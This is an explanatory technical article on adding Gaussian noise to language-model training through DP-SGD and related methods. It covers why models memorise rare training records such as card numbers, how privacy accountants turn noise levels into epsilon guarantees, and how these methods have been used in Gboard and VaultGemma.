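# Adding Gaussian noise to neural network training to limit memorisation: the privacy-utility trade-off in language models

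## What language models memorise and why noise can prevent it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Developers train these models on large collections of text, and they train speech recognisers on recordings paired with transcripts. These collections often contain emails, private messages or phone calls, and the trained model can memorise some of that material word for word. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, describe how Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, trained a chatbot on messages from KakaoTalk, the country's biggest messaging service. The company had tried to remove personal details beforehand, but the chatbot still repeated passages from private conversations to its users.

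One way to limit memorisation is to add random noise during training, usually Gaussian noise, which follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Combined with a cap on how much any single record can change the model, the noise provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy (DP), which means that the trained model would probably have been much the same without that record. However, the model is less accurate and training takes more computation. Whoever trains the model has to decide how much noise to add.

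### How one record leaves a trace

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. At each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "Mary had a little". A good model puts a high probability on "lamb" as the next word and a low one on "the", even though "the" is a common word, because the phrase needs a noun. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens.

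The loss measures a language model's error during training. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The general formula, cross-entropy, sums over the entire vocabulary, but every term except the one for the correct token has a weight of zero (Vassar College course slides, 2025). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 when the correct token has a probability of 0.9 and 2.303 when it has a probability of 0.1.

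Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The training program draws a batch of m records and computes each record's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that record's loss fastest. It averages the gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η · (1/m) · Σ ∇L(xⱼ, θ)

Here θ denotes the weights, L(xⱼ, θ) the loss on record j, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training often runs for several epochs, or full passes through the data, so the same record can change the weights many times.

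Most gradients in a batch overlap. For example, thousands of sentences in which a noun follows "a little" move the weights the same way. No rule of English predicts a random string of digits, so a model that has learned only general patterns can do no better than give each digit a probability of one in ten. The loss is then 2.303 nats per digit, or about 37 nats for a sixteen-digit number. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This derivative is therefore close to zero for a well-predicted word and close to its maximum size for an unpredictable digit. Other records seldom contain the same context, so their gradients do little to cancel the digit's gradient. After the step, the model gives the digit a slightly higher probability when it follows the same preceding digits, and later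 passes raise that probability further.

Carlini and colleagues tracked memorisation batch by batch. They planted a random nine-digit number near the start of a small collection of financial news, turned off shuffling, and measured after every batch how highly the model ranked the number among all others of the same form. The ranking jumped each time a batch contained the number, then fluctuated and sometimes fell during the batches without it. After one epoch, the number ranked in the top eighth of the alternatives. After three epochs, access to the model cut the number of guesses needed to find it by a factor of more than 100.

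### Memorising, learning and overfitting

An office email archive might contain a card number that one person typed once. A model trained on the archive learns from thousands of messages that "my card number is" comes before digits, often in groups of four. This is general learning, because the model would still learn it if any one message were deleted. If the model also gives that card's sixteen digits a higher probability than other sixteen-digit strings, it has memorised the number. The comparison is essential because a high probability alone proves little. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

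Carlini and colleagues tested the card-number case on real data, using emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public during an investigation. They trained a separate small model on the mail of each employee who had sent at least one card or social security number, then searched each model for its most probable digit strings. They recovered three of the ten numbers they looked for, including two card numbers, within a few hours of computing.

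Language models can memorise text without overfitting. An overfitted model has trained for so long on so little data that its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text rises. Memorisation appeared in the Enron models even though the researchers had stopped training each one at its lowest loss on held-out text, before that point. In another experiment, they deliberately overfitted a model on a twentieth of the news collection. Its loss on unseen text was lowest at epoch 10, and its memorisation of the planted number peaked at the same epoch. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, had no significant effect on memorisation. The researchers could also extract the number from a model too small to store a full copy of its training data. They had reduced each of its 600,000 weights to 8 bits, for a total of about 0.6 megabytes, compared with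 1.7 for the compressed training text.

Those networks were tiny by present standards, but the distinction also holds in large ones. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that large models memorise text even after developers have removed most duplicates from the training data, and concludes that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for memorisation. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) adds that models can piece together a memorised passage from several partly overlapping versions rather than one exact copy. It also cites a 2022 finding that memorisation was likely to get worse as models grew, at least without countermeasures.

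Some memorisation is useful. Many names, idioms and facts occur only once or twice in a collection, and a model that retains them can do better on rare cases. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that memorisation may even be a prerequisite for good generalisation. Any defence that limits the influence of single records limits memorisation of rare useful facts as well as private data such as card numbers.

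### Perplexity and word error rate

The usual quality measure for text is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on text that the model did not train on. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a test sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25:

Average loss = (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079 + 1.386) / 4 = 1.386

Perplexity = e^1.386 = 4

On average the model did as well as a uniform guess among four tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect model would reach 1.

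For speech the usual measure is word error rate (WER). It counts the fewest substituted, deleted and inserted words that separate the model's transcript from the correct one, and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "please send the new card to my office" and the model writes "please do send a new card to office":

Errors = 1 substitution ("a" for "the") + 1 deletion ("my") + 1 insertion ("do") = 3

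WER = 3 / 8 = 37.5%

Enough insertions can take the rate above 100%. A wrong article counts as much as a wrong surname.

Quality measures averaged over unseen material don't reveal memorisation, because a stored card number makes practically no difference to the average. Carlini and colleagues trained two versions of one word-level model to nearly identical accuracy with different training settings, but they differed widely in how strongly they memorised a planted sequence. With one of the settings, nine occurrences of the sequence in the training data were enough for it to be extracted. Judging a noise level therefore requires measuring the loss of quality against the non-private baseline, the same model trained without noise. It also requires testing memorisation directly, for instance with canaries, which are random sequences that the tester plants in the training data.

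### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy dates from 2006 and began as a standard for publishing statistics about databases. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that it is a definition and not an algorithm. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training program that takes in a dataset and returns a model's weights. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

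Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small additive term δ. The bound works in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. The probabilities come from the procedure's random choices and require no assumptions about the data. The definition of one record, called the privacy unit, is chosen separately and may be a sequence of tokens, a document or everything from one user.

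A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 2.72 for ε = 1, and 7.39 for ε = 2. When epsilon and delta (δ) are both zero, the outcome cannot depend on the data, so privacy is perfect but the model is useless. Delta must be far smaller than 1/N for a dataset of N records. A procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full exposes somebody every time, yet it meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N because each person's risk is only 1/N.

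To apply the definition to a memorised secret, suppose one training record contains nine random digits, and let S be the outcome that the finished model ranks those digits above every other nine-digit string. A model trained without the record would do this by luck one time in a billion. With an epsilon of 2, training on the record can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus delta. With an epsilon of 20, the factor is about 485 million, and the bound permits a chance of nearly one half. The model may still not memorise the digits, but the guarantee barely limits the chance that it will.

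*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the procedure must be random because a deterministic algorithm's output is fixed for a given input. The only exception is a procedure that returns the same result whatever the data, which is useless. Any other deterministic procedure must give different outputs on some pair of datasets that differ by one record. If S contains only the first of those outputs, the probability that the output is in S is 1 for one dataset and 0 for the other, so the inequality reduces to 1 ≤ δ and the guarantee gives no protection.

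Fioretto and colleagues make the same point with salaries. A company with 25 employees announces that its average salary is $500,000, then hires a 26th and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can now work out that the new employee earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. If the company had added noise to both averages, the difference might have come from the noise. When a training run is exactly repeatable, someone could do the same subtraction with the weights from runs with and without a given example.

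Ordinary training already has some randomness in the starting weights and the order of the records, but that randomness is not calibrated to the influence of one record, and it did not stop the Enron card numbers from leaking. The amount of randomness that differential privacy requires varies enormously with the task. *Efficient derandomization of differentially private counting queries* (2025) cites a proof that, when epsilon is small, a reasonably accurate private answer to a single counting query requires close to one random bit on average, and an estimate that the 2020 US census required 90 terabytes of randomness.

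### What the noise blurs

Noise that hides one record also obscures what the model should learn from all of them, especially patterns that few records share. Fioretto and colleagues calculate the average age of 10,000 people between 0 and 100 years old. One person can shift that average by at most 0.01 years. They scale the noise to this shift, using the Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than the Gaussian. At an epsilon of 0.5, the published average is within about 0.06 years of the true average 95% of the time, and at an epsilon of 1 this margin halves. For a group of 100 people, the same formula gives a margin of about 6 years at an epsilon of 0.5, which would be too large for most purposes.

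Similar arithmetic applies to each step of training. Suppose a record can push the weights in some direction by at most 1 unit, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single record's push is then hard to tell from chance. If 1,000 records push in the same direction, their combined push can reach 1,000 units, and the noise barely affects it. Five records can add up to 5 units, which the noise distorts noticeably but doesn't hide. The noise also changes every weight, including those that the batch gave no reason to change, so the model learns common patterns less precisely too.

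Dwork and Roth see this division as the purpose of DP. Researchers may learn from a medical study that smoking causes cancer, as long as the finding does not depend on whether any one smoker took part. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe the same pattern in a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained with DP from the start at an epsilon of at most 2. If a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model's answers are statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. The model can generally still provide facts that occur in many sequences. Training with DP reduced performance considerably, to about the level of non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

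No formula determines how much of this loss in accuracy to accept. When NIST, the US standards agency, issued its guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025, Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said that there was no simple answer and that the question comes up again with each new application. Two procedures with the same epsilon can differ widely in accuracy, so epsilon alone does not determine the loss.

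Methods differ partly in where they add the noise. In differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the training program caps the length of each record's gradient, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise before it updates the weights. Alternatively, developers can train models on the private data without noise and use them to label other text or audio. They then add noise to these outputs and release only a model trained on the noisy labels.

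## Clipping gradients and adding Gaussian noise

Before running DP-SGD, a developer must choose a token sequence, a document or a user as the privacy unit, because the noise hides the contribution of only one unit.

A sequence is a fixed-length stretch of tokens. It is the simplest unit to implement, since the training program cuts text into such stretches anyway. Sinha and McKenna used sequences of 1,024 tokens for VaultGemma. Their program packed short documents together and split long ones, so a letter that fills three sequences counts as three records, and the guarantee covers each third separately. A document-level guarantee covers the whole letter but not the writer's other letters. A user-level guarantee covers everything one person contributed, which suits messages and dictation, where someone's address may come up in dozens of texts.

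A privacy guarantee for one record also implies a guarantee for a group of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. When delta is zero, a bound of ε for one record becomes k × ε for k records. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) used 93 million records from 392,000 users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, or about 240 records each. An ε of 2 per record would become roughly 480 for an average user, which guarantees practically nothing.

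The program has to clip the gradient of whichever unit the developer has chosen to protect, such as a sentence or a user. Suppose a batch contains 50 sentences from one user, and the program clips each sentence's gradient to length C. That user can then move the sum by up to 50C, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change of C. For a user-level guarantee, the program must combine the user's gradients first and then clip the result, so that each user can move the sum by at most C, however many sentences they wrote.

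### DP-SGD step by step

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the version of DP-SGD that became standard. The developer chooses the clipping norm C, the noise multiplier σ, the expected batch size B, the learning rate η and the number of steps. With N records in the dataset, each step runs as follows:

1. Pick each record independently with probability q = B/N. The number of records picked varies around B.
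2. Compute the gradient of each picked record separately: gᵢ = ∇L(xᵢ, θ).
3. Scale every gradient longer than C down to length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients: S = Σ ḡᵢ.
5. Add Gaussian noise: S̃ = S + z, with z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I). Each weight gets its own independent draw with standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by the expected batch size: g̃ = S̃/B.
7. Update the weights: θ′ = θ − η·g̃.

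After the last step, a privacy accountant converts σ, q and the number of steps into epsilon and delta.

Here is one step for a model with two weights and a batch of three records, with C = 1, σ = 0.6 and B = 3:

Gradients: (3, 4), (0.6, 0), (0, −0.5)

Lengths: 5, 0.6, 0.5

After clipping: (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, 0), (0, −0.5)

Sum: (1.2, 0.3)

Sum plus a noise draw of (−0.4, 0.5): (0.8, 0.8)

Divided by 3: (0.27, 0.27)

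Without clipping, the sum would have been (3.6, 3.5), nearly all of it from the first record. With clipping, deleting that record changes the sum by a vector of length 1, and deleting either of the others changes it by less.

Step 7 can use a more elaborate optimiser than plain gradient descent, such as Adam, which *Training Large ASR Encoders with Differential Privacy* (2024) used for speech recognition. The privacy guarantee still holds because calculations on the noisy gradient reveal nothing more about a record unless they use the training data again.

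### Why clipping comes first, and what it distorts

Ordinary training doesn't limit the length of a gradient. A record that the model predicts very badly can have a gradient hundreds of times as long as the others, and noise of a fixed size would not hide it. Clipping after adding the noise doesn't help, because the record has already moved the sum too far.

Abadi and colleagues explain that there is generally no useful, tight bound on how much one record can change the final weights of a neural network. Noise added only once, to those weights after training, would therefore have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model.

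Clipping also biases the gradient. It shortens long gradients and leaves short ones unchanged, so the average can point in a different direction. For example, in a model with a single weight, if nine records have a gradient of +1 and a tenth has a gradient of −20, the true average is −1.1. With C = 1, the clipped average is +0.8, so the weight moves the opposite way. Limiting the tenth record's influence is useful if it contains somebody's card number, but harmful if it is a sentence in a rare dialect that the developer wants the model to learn.

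A smaller C increases this bias, but a larger C adds more noise, because the noise has standard deviation σC. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training. That median also comes from private data. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a method that estimates the median with noise and adjusts C during training. They used it on next-word prediction models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. For British English, the estimate stabilised and they could fix C at 5. For German, training with the adaptive method made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. They found a fixed C more robust, and about as accurate or slightly better.

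The exact value of C often matters little if the developer also tunes the learning rate. When nearly every gradient is longer than C, doubling C doubles both the clipped gradients and the noise, and halving the learning rate cancels the change. In the speech study, a C of 1.5 clipped the gradients of almost every record and barely affected accuracy.

### How large the noise is

The noise has a component for every weight, so its total length grows with the size of the model. The clipped gradients don't grow, because their length is at most C however many weights there are. A vector of d independent draws with standard deviation s has a length of about s·√d. After the division by B, this gives:

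Length of the noise ≈ σ · C · √d / B

For a model with a billion weights, √d is about 31,600. With σ = 0.6:

B = 512: 0.6 × 31,600 × C / 512 ≈ 37C

B = 500,000: 0.6 × 31,600 × C / 500,000 ≈ 0.04C

The average of the clipped gradients is at most about C long, and usually much shorter because the gradients from different records point in partly different directions. With the smaller batch, the noise is therefore at least 37 times as long as the average gradient. VaultGemma's settings were close to the second case, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences.

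These lengths overstate the problem with the small batch. Along any single direction, including the one that lowers the loss fastest, the noise has a standard deviation of only σC/B, or about 0.001C for B = 512. Nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions unrelated to the gradient, where it still disturbs the model. A lower learning rate reduces this disturbance, but training then needs more steps, and each step uses up some of the privacy budget.

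The developer can shrink the noise by training fewer weights, by lowering σ, which weakens the guarantee, or by enlarging the batch, which takes more computation. For a given model and C, the size of the noise depends only on the ratio σ/B. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones per round and a multiplier of 7. The two settings have almost the same ratio, and final accuracy on more than three keyboard tasks was similar, or slightly better with more phones. The larger multiplier gives a much stronger guarantee.

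This result makes it possible to choose a noise level with little compute. Xu and colleagues recommend using small simulations on public data to find the largest noise multiplier that keeps the model accurate enough, then raising the multiplier and the batch size together until the privacy guarantee is strong enough. The size of the dataset limits how far they can be raised, because larger batches use each record more often.

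### Changes to the training program

DP-SGD requires the gradient of each record in a batch, but ordinary training code computes only the batch's average gradient. At four bytes per weight, one gradient for a billion-weight model takes 4 gigabytes, so storing 512 of them would take about 2 terabytes. Programs avoid this by processing a few records at a time, clipping each record's gradient, adding it to a running total and then discarding it. Abadi and colleagues wrote a TensorFlow operation to compute per-record gradients and reported only a modest slowdown, but the operation did not work for convolutional layers.

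For VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna processed four sequences at a time on each of 2,048 chips and repeated this 64 times before each update. Each update therefore had room for 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the expected batch. Random sampling gives batches of varying size, but the chips work best with a fixed size, so the program filled the empty places with padding and would have trimmed any batch that was too large. Padding took up less than 2% of the places. The team also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to save computation, which let them use larger batches.

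Part of the noise was added in each of the 64 rounds. Variances of independent draws add up, so for a total standard deviation of σC, each round needs noise with a standard deviation of σC/√64, or σC/8.

Batch normalisation, which is common in speech and image networks, has to be removed. It rescales the values inside the network using the mean and spread of the whole batch, so each record's gradient depends on the other records. Removing one record would change all the gradients, so clipping would no longer limit that record's influence to C. The speech study replaced it with group normalisation, which uses only values from the same record. Text models seldom need this change. VaultGemma, for example, uses RMSNorm, which doesn't mix records.

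Some developers also clip each layer separately, giving each its own bound. Standard DP-SGD compares the length of the whole gradient with C, so if one layer has a very long gradient, clipping shrinks all the others with it. The speech study describes one variant that gives every layer the same bound and another that gives larger layers larger bounds. To keep the overall limit at C, the squares of the layer bounds must add up to C². In a model with 25 layers and equal bounds, each layer gets C/5. However, a record whose gradient lies mostly in one layer loses more of it than under standard clipping.

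### Correlated noise

DP-SGD needs less noise for a given epsilon because it picks records at random. A record left out of a batch doesn't affect that step, and an outsider doesn't know which records the program picked. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) explains that the required noise shrinks roughly in proportion to the sampling rate. Training on phones can't rely on this reduction because the server has little control over which phones are available. A phone usually takes part only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network.

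Kairouz and colleagues proposed DP-FTRL, named after an older technique called follow-the-regularised-leader. It uses the fact that in plain gradient descent, the current weights equal the starting weights minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far. The noise in that sum therefore matters more than the noise in any one step. With independent noise, the sum after 1,000 steps contains 1,000 draws, and their combined standard deviation is √1,000 ≈ 32 times that of one draw.

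DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, and builds each running sum from as few blocks as possible. The sum over the first 1,000 steps uses blocks of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps, so it contains only six noise draws. But each gradient enters up to ten blocks, and hiding it in all of them requires draws with √10 times the standard deviation. The noise in the running sum therefore has a standard deviation √6 × √10 ≈ 7.7 times that of one original draw, about a quarter of the figure for independent noise.

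This comparison assumes that the program uses each record once and gets no benefit from random sampling. Kairouz and colleagues found that without that benefit, DP-SGD was less accurate than DP-FTRL at every privacy level they tested. With proper random sampling, DP-SGD was better at small epsilons and DP-FTRL at large ones, unless DP-FTRL used somewhat more computation.

Newer versions of DP-SGD subtract part of the earlier noise at each step. Standard DP-SGD is the special case in which nothing is subtracted. Suppose each step adds a fresh draw of noise and subtracts half of the previous draw. Half of every draw except the latest then cancels out in the running sum. The subtraction reveals a little about earlier steps, so the draws must be about 15% larger for the same privacy guarantee when each record takes part once. After many steps, the running sum still contains about 42% less noise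 than with independent draws.

The best subtraction rules take a lot of memory because they store many earlier draws, each as large as the model. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) present buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT), a method that stores only a few running totals of past noise, which fade at different speeds. On Stack Overflow text at an epsilon of 2, the block method predicted 22.5% of next words correctly. BLT reached 23.1% with three totals, compared with 23.2% for an earlier subtraction method that stored 342 draws. Correlated noise may also become common outside phone training. *DP-λCGD* (2026) describes a version that needs about as much memory as DP-SGD and gives more accurate models.

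### Phone keyboards

Gboard trains its models by federated learning, which keeps the training text on people's phones. In each round, thousands of phones download the current model and train it on what their owners have typed. Each phone clips the entire change in its weights to a maximum length of C and returns it, and the server sums the changes and adds noise. The privacy unit is all the data on one device, which is all of a person's data if they use only one phone.

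Google released the first of these models with a formal guarantee, for Spanish, in February 2022. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) described the guarantee as the first of its kind announced for a production neural network trained directly on user data. The model had an epsilon of 8.9 and a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report that better training practices, including limits on how often each phone takes part, lowered epsilon to 5.37. Replacing the block method with a subtraction method lowered it to 3.42 without using more phones per round.

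McMahan and colleagues compared BLT with the methods already in use for four languages. Delta is again 10⁻¹⁰:

| Language | Estimated population | Earlier method | Epsilon, earlier method | Epsilon, BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | Subtraction | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | Blocks | 9.29 | 3.93 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | Subtraction | 4.82 | 3.46 |
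| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | Blocks | 11.27 | 10.19 |

Accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between the two methods in each language. The size of the population made more difference to the privacy guarantee. In Brazil, no phone had to take part more than once in 2,000 rounds, while in Portugal a phone could take part four times in only 430 rounds, even with fewer phones per round. Roughly doubling the number of phones per round and the noise lowered epsilon to 0.98 in Brazil but only to 8.19 in Portugal.

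Xu and Zhang report epsilons from 0.994 to 13.69 across more than 30 keyboard models. They call an epsilon of 10 reasonable. But at 13.69 the factor e^ε is about 880,000, so the weakest guarantees rule out very little by themselves.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard production model trained on user data had a DP guarantee. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a further gain from a system that uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep data and code isolated. On zCDP, a different privacy scale where smaller values also mean stronger privacy, an English model scored 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

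### Common errors

Errors that leave too little noise are easy to miss because they make the model better. The training curve looks healthy, and the accountant still reports the intended epsilon, since it works from the settings and not from the code. An accuracy suspiciously close to the non-private baseline is a warning sign, but direct tests are more reliable:

| Error | Effect | How it shows |
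|---|---|---|
| Clipping the batch average instead of each record | One record can turn the whole average and move it by up to 2C, but the noise is sized for C/B | Multiply one record's loss by 1,000. Before noise, the averaged gradient should change by at most C/B, but it changes by more |
| Clipping sentences when the unit is a user | A user with many sentences can move the sum by many times C | Remove one heavy user from a batch. The sum before noise changes by more than C |
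| Scaling the noise to the wrong batch size | Too little noise, or too much | Set all gradients to zero and run a step. The noise in the averaged gradient does not have a standard deviation of σC/B |
| Adding the full noise to each of 64 partial batches | Eight times too much noise | The loss stalls early, and the zero-gradient test gives 8σC/B |
| Dividing by the number of records drawn instead of B | Adding one record rescales the whole update, which the standard analysis does not cover | In the zero-gradient test, the size of the noise varies from batch to batch |
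| Leaving batch normalisation in place | One record affects the gradients of all the others | A record's gradient differs when the program computes it alone |

Wrong batch sizes often come from mixing two ways of writing the update. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the division by the batch size, B, so the learning rate has to include it. With B = 500, a learning rate of 0.1 in the averaged form becomes 0.0002 in the paper's form. If a developer then doubles the batch size, they have to halve the learning rate and double the noise multiplier to keep the average step and its noise the same.

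Other errors leave the training code correct but make the reported guarantee wrong. Abadi and colleagues shuffled their data and split it into batches for efficiency, but calculated the guarantee as if they had picked each record independently. In the first published version of DP-FTRL, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that when training runs over several epochs, one user can contribute to several steps and therefore more than once to the same block. After they corrected the theorems and the affected results on three image datasets, DP-FTRL needed a larger epsilon than first reported to outperform DP-SGD in long training runs.

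## Turning a noise level into a privacy guarantee

A noise multiplier of 1 can correspond to an epsilon of 2 or several hundred, depending on how often each record takes part in training. The privacy accountant therefore needs four numbers: the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and a chosen delta. It calculates the smallest epsilon it can prove. The clipping norm doesn't affect epsilon, because the noise scales with it. The learning rate and model size don't affect epsilon either, because the rest of each step uses only the noisy sum.

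For VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna combined the noise multiplier of 0.614 with 100,000 training steps and obtained an epsilon of 2 at a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the 13 trillion training tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, each step sampled roughly one sequence in 25,000.

### Why repetition costs privacy and random sampling saves it

Someone who sees many noisy sums that all contain the same record can average them, and the noise shrinks. For Gaussian noise, k steps with multiplier σ give exactly the same guarantee as a single step with multiplier σ′ = σ/√k. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, use an exact formula for this case, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

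δ = Φ(−σ′ε + 1/(2σ′)) − e^ε · Φ(−σ′ε − 1/(2σ′))

In a training run with σ = 1, T = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ′ is 0.032 and epsilon is about 630 if every record takes part in every step. If each record takes part in only ten steps, and an outsider knows which ten, σ′ rises to 0.32 and epsilon falls to about 18.

With random sampling at q = 0.01, each record still takes part in ten steps on average, but the outsider doesn't know which ones. The record's traces are hidden among about 990 sums that contain only noise and other people's data, and epsilon falls to about 2.

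### From the moments accountant to privacy loss distributions

Accountants work with a quantity called the privacy loss. For a given output o of the training procedure, it is

L = ln(Pr[o | D] / Pr[o | D′])

where D contains the record and D′ does not. A large positive L means that the output strongly suggests the record's presence. If L could never exceed ε, the guarantee would hold with a delta of zero. Gaussian noise puts no ceiling on L, so delta has to cover the rare outputs with larger losses.

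The losses from successive steps add up. The crudest method adds the worst case of every step, which is far too pessimistic, because many steps have a loss near zero or below it. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant in 2016 to take advantage of this. For each step it computes K(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)] for several values of λ. These quantities also add up over the steps, and Markov's inequality turns the total into a bound:

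ε = (T · K(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

Any λ gives a valid epsilon, so the accountant keeps the smallest. In the example with σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the best whole number is λ = 7, for which K is 0.00626:

ε = (1,000 × 0.00626 + 11.51) / 7 = 2.5

In 2017, Ilya Mironov proposed Rényi differential privacy, a separate privacy definition based on the same moments. Later accountants track the whole distribution of L, called the privacy loss distribution (PLD), instead of only its moments. They compute the distribution for one step on a fine grid, combine T copies numerically, and use the result to calculate the delta for each epsilon.

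The tighter calculation can lower the reported epsilon considerably. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The Rényi accountant gave an epsilon of 3.43 and the PLD accountant gave 1.96. The training run is the same in both cases, so an older model with a larger reported epsilon may be no less private than a newer one.

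### A formula for rough estimates

After many steps the total privacy loss is roughly normal, by the central limit theorem. The whole run then behaves like a single release with Gaussian noise of multiplier 1/μ. Bu, Dong and colleagues derived the value of μ in 2019:

μ = q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

For q = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the factor q·√T is 0.316. Putting σ′ = 1/μ into the exact Gaussian formula, with δ = 10⁻⁵, gives these values:

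| σ | μ | Epsilon, approximate | Epsilon, moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 12 | 17 |

Halving the noise multiplier σ from 1 to 0.5 raises epsilon more than sevenfold, because e^(1/σ²) − 1 rises from 1.7 to 53.6. Below a multiplier of about 1, small reductions in noise therefore weaken the privacy guarantee a lot.

Unlike the moments accountant, the approximate formula does not give proven upper bounds, and it can be badly wrong when each record is used only a few times. In the one-pass example with 10,000 steps, it gives an epsilon of 0.28, compared with 1.96 from the PLD accountant. The formula is useful for narrowing down the noise multiplier, but a published epsilon should come from a PLD or Rényi accountant.

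### What epsilon means for one secret

Suppose that somebody tries to guess a secret from the finished model, and that only one training record contains it. The guesser may use any method and may know every other record. Let S be the set of models from which this person would arrive at the right answer. A model trained without the record carries no information about the secret, so it falls into S only with the prior chance p of a lucky guess. The definition of differential privacy then gives, for the model trained with the record:

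Chance of a correct guess ≤ e^ε · p + δ

For a random nine-digit number and an epsilon of 2, the first term is again 7.4 in a billion, and VaultGemma's delta raises the total to about 7.5 in a billion. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, the second term is much larger than the first, and the bound weakens to about 1 in 100,000.

That larger figure partly reflects the choice of delta, because one training run satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta. For σ = 1 in the running example, the moments accountant gives an epsilon of 2.5 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ and 3.9 at a delta of 10⁻⁹. The second pair limits the chance of guessing the number to about 48 in a billion. Epsilon at a very small delta is therefore more useful for assessing the risk to long random secrets.

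Secrets with few possible values get much less protection. If the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, e^ε · p exceeds 1 at an epsilon of 2 and the bound is useless. Applying the definition to wrong guesses gives a better one. Without the record the guesser is wrong half the time, so with it the chance of being wrong is at least 0.5/7.39, or 7%. The guesser can therefore be right up to 93% of the time. Here are the limits for several epsilons, ignoring delta:

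| Epsilon | Nine-digit number | Yes-or-no fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a billion | 82% |
| 2 | 7.4 in a billion | 93% |
| 10 | 1 in 45,000 | 99.998% |
| 20 | 49% | Practically 100% |

By convention, an epsilon of up to 1 counts as strong, up to 10 as reasonable, and above 10 as weak, though the guarantee doesn't change abruptly at 1 or 10. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) treats values far above 10 as outside the range commonly regarded as meaningful. At an epsilon of 10, the guarantee still protects a card number fairly well but does almost nothing for a yes-or-no medical diagnosis. Epsilon sets a worst-case limit, so a real attacker may guess far less accurately than it allows.

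### Shuffled batches

Most training programs shuffle the dataset, split it into equal-sized batches and work through them. Many developers, like Abadi and colleagues, then report an epsilon calculated for Poisson sampling, the method specified for DP-SGD, which picks each record independently.

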